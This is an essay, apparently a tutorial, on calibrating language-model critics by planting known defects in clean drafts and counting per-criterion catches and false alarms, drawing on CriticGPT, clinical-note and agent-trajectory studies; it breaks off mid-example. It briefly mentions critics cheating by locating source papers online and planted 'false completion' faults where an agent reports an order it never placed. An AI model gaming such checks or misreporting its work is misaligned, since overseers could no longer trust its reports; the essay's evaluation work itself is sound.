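# Calibrating an AI critic with planted defects: detection and false-positive rates for each criterion

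## What a planted-defect test of a critic measures

A critic is a language model that reads a draft and reports where the draft breaks a rubric. Developers use critics to score other models' answers and to point human reviewers to errors they might overlook. A planted-defect test shows how far to trust a critic's reports. The tester takes drafts that have passed a careful check, plants known errors in copies, and runs the critic on both versions. For each criterion in the rubric, the tester counts how often the critic catches the planted error and how often it objects to a sound draft.

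Here is a small invented test on a real source. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported an experiment with people who review papers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Suppose a model has written this summary of the abstract:

In one study, 607 reviewers received three papers with planted errors. On the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Training had only a small effect. Editors cannot count on reviewers to catch most major errors.

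The rubric has three criteria: the source supports every claim, the summary gives the main conclusion, and the writer adds no opinions. The tester confirms that the summary meets all three, then makes a copy in which 2.58 becomes 2.85. Nothing else changes. The critic reads the two versions separately, without knowing which is which, and returns these verdicts:

| Criterion | Unaltered draft | Copy with 2.85 |
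|---|---|---|
| The source supports every claim | pass | flag: wrong average |
| The summary gives the main conclusion | pass | pass |
| The writer adds no opinions | flag: "only a small effect" | flag: "only a small effect" |

The critic caught the planted defect on the first criterion. On the third, it wrongly flagged a finding as an opinion, since Schroter and colleagues themselves call the effects small. Someone who saw only the two objections to the altered copy might have thought the critic was thorough. We need the unaltered draft to see that one of those objections is unrelated to any defect.

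A *criterion* is one separately judged requirement of a rubric. A *planted defect* is a known violation of a criterion that the tester puts into a draft on purpose, recording its place and type. (A *natural defect* is one that the draft's author made without anyone asking for it.) A *clean draft* is one that the tester has checked and found free of defects on the criteria under test, and the clean draft from which a defective copy was made is that copy's *clean parent*. For any one criterion there are then four possible outcomes:

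| | Critic flags the criterion | Critic passes the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Draft has a planted defect on it | catch | miss |
| Draft is clean on it | false alarm | correct pass |

Each row gives one rate. The *detection rate* is catches divided by the sum of catches and misses. The *false-positive rate* is false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes. Neither rate means much alone, because a critic can get a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing.

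The example also shows why testers keep the criteria apart. It yields a catch and a correct pass on the first criterion and a false alarm on the third. On the second it yields a correct pass, but it doesn't show whether the critic would notice a missing conclusion. To test that, the tester would have to delete the conclusion from another copy. Pooling the criteria would hide such gaps. If a test has equal numbers of unsupported claims and missing conclusions, a critic that catches 95% of the former and 15% of the latter has an average detection rate of 55%, which is 40 percentage points from its rate on either criterion.

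### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

A more familiar way to evaluate a critic is to compare its verdicts with people's. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* that earlier studies had reported strong correlations between model and human evaluations, but they argue that relying on model evaluators requires finer-grained evidence. Measuring agreement has two separate problems, and the first is arithmetic.

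Suppose five of 100 drafts break a criterion and the human raters judge every draft correctly. A critic that passes everything agrees with the raters on 95 drafts. A second critic catches all five defects but also flags ten of the 95 sound drafts, so it agrees with the raters on only 90. Agreement therefore ranks the first critic higher, even though it detects no defects. Statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, fix this case (the critic that passes everything scores zero), but they still measure whether the critic matches the raters, not whether it is right about the drafts.

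Raters miss defects, so agreement with them becomes a more misleading measure of a critic as the critic gets better relative to the raters. If 5 of 100 drafts are defective and the raters notice only two of them, a critic that copies their verdicts exactly has 100% agreement but a detection rate of 40%. A critic that flags all five defective drafts and nothing else has only 97% agreement, because the three defects the raters missed are counted as its mistakes.

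Missed defects on this scale are quite realistic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people, working without help, found the intended flaw 27% of the time. On ordinary model-written summaries, unaided labelers found something to criticise in 54% of cases, and labelers who could see a model's critiques did so in 78%. Some of the extra criticism may have been unfounded, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the unaided labelers missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) also reports that its critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

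The tester knows about a planted defect from having made it, so no rater has to find it first. The test still needs human judgement. Someone has to check that the clean drafts are clean, because if they miss a natural defect, a critic that correctly reports it will be counted as raising a false alarm. Someone also has to check that the edit really broke the criterion. These jobs are narrower than finding every defect in an unfamiliar draft, and the tester can spend much more time on them than a rater working through a queue. However, the detection rate covers only the kinds of defects the tester thought to plant, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

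### Two meanings of calibration

Testers often describe this procedure as calibrating the critic, and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Calibration here means the same thing as it does for measuring instruments. To calibrate a kitchen scale, someone puts known weights on it and records how far off the readings are. For a critic, planted defects and clean drafts serve as the known weights, and the detection and false-positive rates for each criterion are the record of its errors. The user can then adjust the critic or allow for those errors when reading its output.

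In machine learning and forecasting, calibration more often means a match between stated confidence and accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Some critics do produce numbers to which this applies. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, computed a "critiqueability score" from the probabilities that their model assigned to answering yes or no when asked whether a summary contained flaws:

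$$\text{score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

A critic's scores are calibrated in one sense if summaries with a score of 0.7 turn out to be flawed about 70% of the time, but a critic can meet this standard without being able to find defects. If 5% of drafts are defective, a critic that assigns every draft a 5% chance of a defect is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell bad drafts from good ones. If a critic gives only verdicts, without confidence scores, a tester can still measure its detection and false-positive rates. From here on, calibration means checking a critic against known samples.

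### From radar screens to model graders

Testing a watcher with secretly planted cases is much older than language models. Operators in SAGE, the computerised air-defence network that the United States built during the Cold War, watched radar screens for events that almost never happened, and their attention drifted. The system therefore put artificial events on the screens, mainly to keep the operators alert. Since the system could distinguish these events from real ones, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing. Sonar operators have much the same problem, with very few targets and usually no feedback on their performance. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) studied injected signals as a remedy in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*.

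Gerald Weinberg brought the practice to software at the start of the 1970s in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, calling it "bebugging". He proposed slipping random errors into a program, keeping a hidden record of their locations and types, and counting how many the programmer found. The detection rate for these known errors would serve as an estimate of the rate for unknown ones. Weinberg was mostly interested in training programmers and curing their overconfidence, but Harlan Mills of IBM soon used seeded faults to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. Weinberg conceded that nobody could imitate real bugs as well as SAGE could imitate real aircraft, a weakness that planted-defect tests still have.

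Mutation testing, which developed later in the same decade, shifted the target to the suite of tests that normally comes with a program. To evaluate the suite, the method makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as an "and" turned into an "or", and runs the suite on every copy. The suite detects a changed copy (a "mutant") if some test gives a different result on it than on the original. The suite's score is the share of mutants it detects. A test of a critic has the same structure, with drafts in place of programs and the critic in place of the suite.

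Two assumptions justify testing with small artificial changes. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues) assumes that the programmer is competent and understood the task, so a wrong program is at least close to a right one. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) adds the "coupling effect": in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. Neither assumption obviously holds for prose. A critic that notices a wrong number may well miss an argument that doesn't follow, which is a good reason to plant several types of defect rather than assume that results for one type apply to the others.

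Mutation testing also has a problem that arises with text. Some changes do not alter what a program does, for instance because they fall in code that never runs. No test can detect these "equivalent mutants", and weeding them out can take a lot of work even in small programs. The counterpart in a draft is an edit that was meant to break a criterion but didn't. The critic is right to pass it, but a tester who doesn't notice that the edit didn't work will record a miss. Mutation testing has no use for a false-positive rate, because it takes the suite's results on the original program as its baseline. A critic, however, may object to the original draft too, so the tester has to count how often it does.

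Medical journals have also tested human critics with planted errors. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) put 10 major and 13 minor errors into a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the paper. In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. No reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the field.

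The BMJ experiment from the opening example was larger, with 607 reviewers. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned them to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training made little difference. A later Cochrane review of ten studies similarly found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

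Detection varied considerably by type of error. Reviewers in the BMJ experiment caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper named it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Reviewers did poorly at finding errors concerning the context of the study. An editor who knew only that reviewers find about three errors in nine would not know which ones to check for personally. The experiment could not measure a false-positive rate because all three papers contained planted errors and nobody reviewed a clean version.

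In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test a language-model critic, in the experiment with misleading summaries. They had trained a model to critique summaries and wanted to know whether its critiques helped people. Labelers who saw the critiques reported more problems, but they were shown up to eight suggestions and might have accepted some that were wrong. So Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to describe the flaw each had intended, and then to check whether other labelers had found it. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted labelers', so the model's help increased detection without noticeably increasing the share of invalid criticisms.

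This tested people working with a critic, not the critic alone. It also could not have produced a false-positive rate for the model's critiques, because Saunders and colleagues made the model write a critique even when the summary was perfect. (The separate critiqueability score could be used to decide whether to ask for one.) In 2024 two projects extended the method. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into model-written code and describe each one, and used the results to train and test a critic called CriticGPT. Doddapaneni and colleagues assembled 2,400 altered answers, sorted by type of change and paired with their originals. They made 516 of the alterations harmless, so that an evaluator that marked those down would be reacting to the editing itself.

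## Preparing clean drafts and planting the defects

Most of the work in a planted-defect test comes before anyone runs the critic. A mistake in choosing the criteria, checking the drafts or making the edits later looks like an error by the critic, and the final rates won't show where it came from.

### Choosing criteria that one edit can break

Suppose a rubric has "helpful, factual, and clear" as a single criterion, and a tester changes a date in a copy of a good answer. The copy is less factual and perhaps less helpful, but just as clear. People could reasonably disagree about whether it fails the criterion, so if a critic passes it, the tester can't tell whether the critic made a mistake. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wording to show how a vague rubric can mislead a critic. In its example, a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window for electronics may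 get a high score even though the policy allows 30 days.

Roy and colleagues put every criterion through five pass/fail tests, with three language models voting on each. To pass them all, a criterion must meet these conditions:

- It measures a single behaviour.
- Its scoring conditions do not contradict each other.
- A judge can evaluate it from the prompt, the response and any supplied context.
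- Its conditions for high and low scores are concrete enough to apply.
- It has a clear scope, so a judge knows when it applies.

The tests were designed for rubrics in general, but they matter particularly to a tester who wants to plant defects. If a judge cannot evaluate a criterion from the record ("the writer read the whole study"), no edit to the draft can visibly break it. Problems caused by unclear scope are easier to overlook. Under a criterion like "mentions limitations where relevant", the tester can delete a limitation, but a critic that passes the edited draft may have judged that the limitation wasn't relevant.

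Many criteria fail at least one of the five tests. When Roy and colleagues tested rubrics from six automated methods, including their own, the average criterion passed between 2.1 and 4.5 tests, depending on the method. Passing more tests didn't always mean more agreement between judges. Criteria from the method with the highest agreement passed 3.4 tests on average, while those from another method passed 4.4 and had some of the lowest agreement. A well-formed criterion lets the tester plant a clear defect, but critics may still apply it differently.

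Each of the five tests covers one criterion, so they don't catch overlap between criteria. Roy and colleagues merge two similar criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. A tester can adapt this rule to check for overlap by asking, for each pair, whether a draft could break one criterion and still satisfy the other. The rubric in the opening example fails this check. An added opinion is also a claim that the source doesn't support, so any edit that breaks the rule against opinions also breaks the first criterion. Narrowing the first criterion to "the source supports every factual claim" fixes the problem.

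### Checking the clean drafts

The easiest way to get clean drafts is to borrow ones that experts wrote. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked whether this is safe. They wanted to test critics that look for mistakes in a clinical note by comparing it with the transcript of the consultation. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, already paired transcripts with notes by clinicians. PriMock57 has recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench has simulated American consultations.

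Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of these notes against their transcripts, with instructions to accept valid paraphrases. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient's case. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing facts were the most common, but the notes also contained plain errors, unsupported statements and guesses recorded as facts. For example, one clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

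The 100% figure comes from a single model with a strict standard, and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. But even if three quarters of the material discrepancies were quibbles, the average PriMock57 note would still have more than two real ones, which is too many for a clean draft.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts and repaired the notes to match it:

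1. A model read each transcript, without seeing any note, and wrote a fact sheet. The sheet listed facts that a complete note must contain, wrong claims that a note might plausibly make, and moments in the consultation where a note-writer could easily slip. Each required fact was a single statement with a supporting quotation from the transcript, and anything ambiguous in the transcript had to stay ambiguous on the sheet.
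2. Three model critics checked the sheet. One asked whether the transcript supported it, another whether the right facts were on it, and another whether anything had leaked in from outside the transcript. A sheet with serious problems got one revision, and Fox and colleagues generally dropped it if the problems remained.
3. A model compared the clinician's note with the transcript and the fact sheet, listed the discrepancies, and fixed the material ones with as few changes as possible, keeping the clinician's style.
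4. Another pass checked the repaired note. Notes that failed went through one more round of fixing and checking.

This process relies heavily on models, so the fact sheets need checking. Fox and colleagues had written 30 consultations themselves and listed the required facts for each. On the 27 whose new sheets passed the three critics, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their lists. It also found 13 important facts missing from those lists.

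Real recordings were harder. With the first version of the instructions, 19 of the 57 PriMock57 fact sheets still had serious problems after revision, in part because the model had turned garbled audio into confident statements of fact. Fox and colleagues rewrote the instructions to address the causes they had found. They also removed a header containing the actor's brief, which was not part of the consultation, and allowed themselves to delete a disputed entry from the list of wrong claims instead of discarding the whole sheet. These changes reduced the losses to four sheets. Testing the method only on tidy, invented consultations would not have shown that it needed them.

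The repairs took about 19 edits per note in PriMock57 and 16 in ACI-Bench. 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest final check, and Fox and colleagues kept them and logged the failures. A "clean" note in their test is complete against its fact sheet but may have other faults. It is also more complete than the notes busy clinicians normally write.

One can also select clean drafts instead of repairing flawed ones. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this for critics that review AI agents working in a simulated health-record system. Each draft is a trajectory, the record of everything the agent looked up, ordered and reported. Ghafouri ran two agents twice on each of 315 tasks and kept a trajectory only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules. Under those rules, for instance, the agent had to have the right patient,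 look at the required laboratory results before placing an order, and report values that matched the records.

The stricter rules caught problems in 9 of the 587 trajectories that the grader had accepted. In each one, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Skipped laboratory checks were also one of the faults that Ghafouri later planted.

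The drafts that pass selection may not cover everything the tester wants to examine. Ghafouri had few suitable agent runs for medication orders, so added trajectories scripted from the benchmark's reference solutions. These make up 56 of the 193 clean trajectories, including 32 of the 34 that involve medication orders.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers to test AI systems that review research, but didn't check the original papers for existing errors. When a system reported something other than a planted error, there was no way to tell whether it was right, so the test could measure detection but not false positives.

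### Planting the defect

A computer program can plant a defect by following a fixed rule. Ghafouri made 416 faulty trajectories in this way, using eight types of fault. These are some of them:

| Fault | Edit |
|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Replace the patient's record number with another real patient's |
| Wrong dose | Multiply or divide a potassium or magnesium dose by ten |
| Wrong unit | Keep the number but change the unit, for example from mEq to mg |
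| Skipped check | Delete the laboratory lookup that should come before an order |
| False completion | Delete an order but leave the agent's report that it placed one |

With an edit like this, the tester knows exactly what changed and where, but the program still has to update the parts of the draft that depend on the change. If it multiplies a dose by ten in the order but leaves the old dose in the agent's final answer, the copy also contradicts itself, and a critic could catch the contradiction without knowing anything about doses. Ghafouri's program therefore updated the final answer to match. When an edit changed a request for data, Ghafouri sent the altered request to a fresh server and used the real response.

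Fixed rules work well on health records, which have labelled fields. In prose, they can change numbers, names, dates and units, but they can't easily produce an argument that doesn't follow, as a language model can. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used models to write contradictions into 257 AI conference papers. Their program replaced the relevant passage in each paper's source files and compiled a new PDF, so the altered paper looked like any other.

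A model that writes the edits may change more than it should. It may improve a nearby sentence, or remove a claim but still hint at it somewhere else. A mechanical validator can catch some of these changes by comparing the edited copy with the clean draft. For added or altered content, Fox and colleagues accepted an edit only if all the changes fell in one continuous block and affected no more than 30 words. When an edit failed their checks, they had the model try again, up to three times.

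Validators need testing too. The first version of Fox and colleagues' validator rejected 210 of 411 pairs, including 20 that came with consultations they had written themselves. Many of the rejected edits were good, such as deleting one short section or replacing one line with another. After they loosened the limits, 97 pairs failed. They allowed themselves only this one revision and made it before any model judged what the edits meant, so they could not adjust the limits until they liked the results.

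For later omission defects, they stopped asking a model to rewrite the note. A program deleted the relevant text, and a model only cleaned up afterwards. Of 277 planned pairs, 104 needed no cleanup. In 65, the model fixed punctuation, such as a stray full stop left after the program deleted a clause about vomiting. In 77, it trimmed a neighbouring clause that no longer made sense. In the other 31, the validator rejected the model's edit, so they kept the deletion without cleanup. This method keeps the model from rewriting most of the draft, but it only works for defects that consist of missing text.

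McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert the bugs for CriticGPT, a procedure they called tampering. The researchers started with ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python code and kept only the largest block of code from each. After inserting each bug, the contractor explained it in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. Anyone who later judged a critique could check it against this explanation instead of working out what was wrong with the program themselves.

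The contractors could also test their bugs on a critic. Because a model may write a different critique each time it reads the same code, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to confirm that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for model critics and for themselves.

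It is worth working out what a filter like this does. Suppose the critic has a probability $p$ of catching a particular bug on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The bug passes the filter unless the critic catches it all three times:

$$\Pr[\text{passes}] = 1 - p^3$$

The filter removes bugs that the critic almost always finds and leaves most of the others. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the filter in 88% of cases, one it catches 90% of the time passes in 27%, and one it catches 99% of the time passes in 3%.

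Such filtering is useful for training a critic, which was the main purpose of CriticGPT's data, but it complicates measurement. A critic will have a lower detection rate on bugs filtered against it than on all the bugs the contractors thought of. It will also be at a disadvantage when compared with a critic that wasn't used for filtering. McAleese and colleagues changed the filtering critic twice, so they filtered much of their training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early CriticGPT. For a fair comparison, a tester could filter with a critic that isn't in the test.

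McAleese and colleagues also tested whether tampering left traces that revealed the bugs. They trained *discriminators*, language models that read a piece of code and estimate the probability that it is good, and used them to predict whether someone had tampered with it. On an even mix of altered and unaltered code, small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with model size. If contractors had left a telltale sign, such as an odd style of comment, small models should have detected it.

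A discriminator is a poor measure of how hard bugs are to catch. In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

In the last step, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one, the "gold critique", from the contractor's own explanations. Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, which is a good reason to have someone other than the person who planted a defect grade the critic's response to it.

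Human tampering is expensive, and people choose which errors to plant. The planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than bugs that raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. I expect most test sets to need a mixture of methods. Programs are the obvious choice for inserting wrong values and deleting text, models can write contradictions in bulk, and people are worth the cost for mistakes that take expertise to invent.

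### Checking that the edit broke one criterion

An edit can pass every mechanical test without creating the intended defect. For example, a fact deleted from one part of a document can still appear in another. Fox and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to remove single facts from clinical notes. Before deleting anything, they used one model to list every place where a note stated a given fact and a model from another company to check the list. The second model corrected the entries for 23% of the facts. Of the 1,791 facts in the notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. The share was 52% among critical points where a note-writer might plausibly make a mistake.

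They then made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. Of these, 121 passed simple automated checks, such as whether the edit had added new text or deleted another listed fact. Two models from different families then checked whether the fact was gone, whether every deleted passage had stated it, whether all the other facts were still there, and whether the note read naturally. A third reading settled disagreements, and 71 of the 126 attempts passed all the checks.

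Some of the 55 failures had more than one problem. In 29, part of the supposedly deleted fact was still in the note. In 28, the note looked as if someone had cut a piece out of it. The edit had removed other facts in 18 cases and deleted text that didn't state the target fact in 15. Fox and colleagues discarded the failures without trying to patch them. The 29 notes that kept part of the fact were much like equivalent mutants in software testing, because the intended omission hadn't happened.

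Some removals failed partly because the target covered several facts at once, such as a patient's "past surgical and medical history", so it was unclear what would count as removing it. Fox and colleagues identify this as the biggest single cause of failed removals and suggest using only single statements in future. A criterion that passes the test for measuring one behaviour can still be hard to break if the target chosen under it contains several facts.

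When Fox and colleagues gave the checkers the transcript, the checkers reported that the fact was still present, because it was still in the transcript. They needed to see the note and nothing else. A different criterion might require the source as well, since nobody can confirm that an altered figure contradicts the source without reading it.

Since so many facts appeared more than once, Fox and colleagues also made copies in which they removed a fact's main statement and left another mention of it in place. This was easier: 114 of 151 attempts passed. Together with pairs from an earlier version of the test, these gave 500 pairs, of which 495 are for evaluation. (They had used the consultations behind the other five to develop a prompt.)

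| Planted defect | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fact removed completely | 150 |
| Main statement removed, fragment left | 86 |
| Main statement removed, full restatement left | 57 |
| Unsupported content added | 95 |
| Existing content altered | 107 |

Whether the 57 copies with a full restatement are defective depends on the wording of the criterion. In one example, an examination finding is missing from the examination section, but the clinician's overall impression still refers to it. That is a defect if the criterion says that findings belong in the examination section. If the criterion says only that the note must record the finding, the copy arguably meets it, and a critic that passes the copy is right. Fox and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by labelling each pair with how much of the fact survives, so that others can count the groups separately.

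All 202 pairs with added or altered content come from the earlier version of the set, while most of the omissions are new. A difference in detection between omissions and other defects could therefore partly reflect how Fox and colleagues made the pairs. The difference didn't shrink when they repeated the comparison using only the new omissions, but building both kinds in the same way would have been cleaner.

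In a test with a longer rubric, someone also needs to check the altered copy against every other criterion. Deleting a definition might violate a completeness criterion and also make a later paragraph impossible to follow. If the critic then flags the paragraph for clarity, it has raised an *off-target flag*, a flag on one criterion caused by a defect planted under another. The flag would be reasonable, but the answer key would not include it.

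### Setting difficulty and severity

Litvak drew up a list of 62 types of error in experimental psychology, covering statistics, the validity of measurements, causal claims and other subjects, and used it to choose the first 100 errors, ten for each paper. Leading models caught so many that the test didn't show which were better. After several attempts, Litvak made the test hard enough by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper Litvak removed a statistical transformation needed for a meta-analysis, and in another, the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

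On the final version, the best of 11 systems and settings caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93 different errors. The seven that they all missed were deletions. One removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before running it) and about having reported all its measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked.

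Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but only spot-checked the errors and didn't read all ten papers closely to confirm them. Without an explicit criterion such as "the paper says whether the authors preregistered the study", it is hard to be sure that all seven deletions left a defect. Some may show real blind spots, and others may be edits that a reasonable reviewer would let pass. These seven cases most needed a full check because they are the most interesting result of the test.

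The first version also shows how much a detection rate depends on who chose the defects. The same models could have scored close to 100% on Litvak's earlier errors. A tester who wants to compare critics can reasonably drop defects that every critic catches. But if the aim is to estimate how often a critic will catch errors in real work, dropping the easy defects makes it look worse than it is. The tester can keep both easy and hard defects and record the difficulty of each.

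A defect's severity is separate from how hard it is to spot, since a missing drug allergy is dangerous even if it is easy to spot. Teo and colleagues first picked sentences at random and had a model contradict them. Some of the errors contradicted a claim in the abstract and others changed a minor implementation detail, so it made little sense to count them equally. They then had a model turn each paper into a network of claims, evidence, methods, experimental details and theorems, with an exact quotation for each item. They measured severity by the number of links between an item and the nearest main claim, which ranged from zero for a main claim itself to eight. Choosing one item at each distance gave them 1,164 altered papers from the 257 originals.

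Teo and colleagues point out that reviewing systems caught fewer contradictions as the distance grew, and take this as support for their measure. I find that evidence only partly convincing, because papers tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so contradicting one creates conflicts in more places. The distance may measure how visible an error is as well as how much it matters.

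Ghafouri graded each fault's severity with fixed rules based on an established scale for medication errors, so anyone who applies the rules gets the same grades. A dose ten times too high gets the most severe grade, and a dose ten times too low gets the next one down. Failing to replace a patient's magnesium also gets the most severe grade if the level is below 1.0 mg/dL. No clinician reviewed the grades, and only 12 of the 416 faults have the most severe grade, which is too few to say much about how critics handle the most dangerous errors.

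When the grades require judgement, a written standard helps. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same 171 possible errors without one. They agreed 66% of the time, but much of that was chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. Fox and colleagues then wrote instructions that take the grader through a series of questions:

- Would the next clinician to read the note plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
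- Does the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk, even if nothing changes today? That also makes it critical.
- Does it materially weaken the note as a record? Then it is "supporting", the middle grade.
- Anything else is peripheral.

With these instructions, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 possible errors. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because both the models and the errors had changed, but kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56 when the instructions were used in a design closer to the original. Where the graders disagreed, Fox and colleagues took the lower grade. An outside clinician later used the same instructions on 12 errors from a related study, and matched the existing grade on nine and differed by one step on the other three. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging.

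### Harmless edits and giveaways

A critic might flag an altered draft because of some trace of the editing rather than the defect itself. Comparing the altered draft with its clean original doesn't rule this out, since only the altered draft has been edited. To check, the tester adds copies with *harmless edits*, which change the draft but break no criterion. Ghafouri made 60 of these by reordering the fields in a request or adding a trailing zero to a reported number (1.8 became 1.80). All 60 passed the same two checks as the clean trajectories.

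Harmless edits are most informative when they resemble the harmful ones. Reordering two fields is a much smaller change than deleting a laboratory check, so a critic could ignore the reordering and still react to gaps in a trajectory. If the defects are deletions, some harmless edits should delete text that no criterion requires. If a model wrote the defects, the same model should write some harmless rewordings, in case the critic is responding to its style. Harmless edits also need checking, because a paraphrase can introduce a defect by accident, for example by changing "may reduce" to "reduces".

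It is best to plant one defect per copy, as Teo and colleagues did by making a separate version of the paper for each contradiction. Litvak put ten errors in each paper so that each system had to review ten papers instead of a hundred, which considerably reduces the work when documents are long. But a reviewer that reports only the most serious problems may leave out errors it would have mentioned had they been alone, and one deletion can remove the evidence that would have exposed another error. If a tester must combine defects, it helps to put them in unrelated passages and under different criteria.

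Planted defects can also contain giveaways, features that let a critic find the defect without understanding it. Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 of their model-written contradictions in context. The readers judged that 34% did not flow coherently from sentence to sentence and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Teo and colleagues note that some awkwardness is unavoidable because a contradiction will often clash with the sentences around it. But a critic that flags every awkward transition will catch some of these defects without noticing the contradiction.

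Discriminators like those for CriticGPT can help find such problems, although a good discriminator may have succeeded by spotting the defects themselves. It is stronger evidence of a problem if a small, weak model can pick out the altered drafts but cannot explain what is wrong with them. If the discriminator also picks out drafts with harmless edits, it is responding to the editing.

A critic with internet access can cheat more directly by finding the original paper and comparing the two versions. Teo and colleagues, who took their papers from arXiv, a public repository, acknowledge this risk. The tester can switch off web access during the test or use unpublished drafts. Publishing the test set creates a similar problem later, because anyone developing a critic can then see the answers. Litvak published everything anyway, reasoning that the method mattered more than this particular set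 and that someone else could repeat it with ten new papers.

### A worked example

Here is an invented source:

In March 2024 the city library stopped charging late fees at four of its nine branches. Over the next year, borrowers at those branches returned 94% of books, compared with 91% the year before. At the other five branches, the figure stayed at 91%. Loans rose by 8% at the branches without fees. We conclude that ending late fees did not make borrowers less likely to return books.

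And here is a clean summary of it:

The city library stopped charging late fees at four of its nine branches in March 2024. Borrowers there returned 94% of books over the next year, up from 91%, while the other branches stayed at 91%. Loans at the four branches rose by 8%. The library concludes that ending the fees did not make people less likely to return books.

The rubric is the one from the opening example with two changes in wording. The source must support every factual claim, the summary must state the main conclusion, and the writer must add no opinions. The tester makes four copies:

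| Copy | Edit | Criterion broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | "rose by 8%" becomes "rose by 18%" | The source supports every factual claim |
| B | Delete the last sentence | The summary states the main conclusion |
| C | "The library concludes" becomes "The library rightly concludes" | The writer adds no opinions |
| D | "Loans at the four branches rose by 8%" becomes "Loans rose by 8% at the four branches" | None |

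For copy A, we change the number of loans because nothing else in the paragraph depends on it, so the critic has to compare it with the source to find the error. If we changed the most important figure from 94% to 84% instead, the summary would report a fall in returns (and still say "up from 91%") just before concluding that they hadn't fallen. A critic could notice that contradiction without looking at the source.

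Copy B fails because the criterion says the summary must "state" the main conclusion. A reader can still work out the conclusion from the figures, so if the criterion said "give" instead, a critic could defend passing the copy. Fox and colleagues faced the same question when listing where each note mentioned a fact, and decided not to count passages from which a reader could only infer it. The tester also has to check that no other sentence states the conclusion. If the summary had opened with "Borrowers still return their books without late fees", deleting the last sentence would not have created the defect.

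Copy C adds the word "rightly," which is the writer's own verdict on the library's reasoning. The word makes no factual claim about the trial, so it doesn't affect the other two criteria. Copy D is the harmless edit. Because copy B is a deletion, the tester might also want a harmless copy that drops the sentence about loans, which no criterion requires. If the critic flags that copy for a missing conclusion, it is probably reacting to the shorter text.

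For each defect, the tester records the location, type and severity and writes a short explanation, such as "the source gives the rise in loans as 8%". Someone who hasn't seen these records then applies all three criteria to the clean summary and every copy. They should find one broken criterion in each of A, B and C, and none in the clean summary or the harmless copies. If they get any other result, the tester should replace the copy or reconsider the wording of the criterion before testing the critic.

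## Deciding what counts as a catch and what counts as a false alarm

Suppose the tester runs a critic on copy A of the library summary, in which an 8% rise in loans has become 18%. The critic gives the draft 4 out of 5 and fails it on the first criterion, which requires the source to support every factual claim. It quotes the altered sentence, "Loans at the four branches rose by 18%", and comments that the source reports this rise for the whole library, not for four branches.

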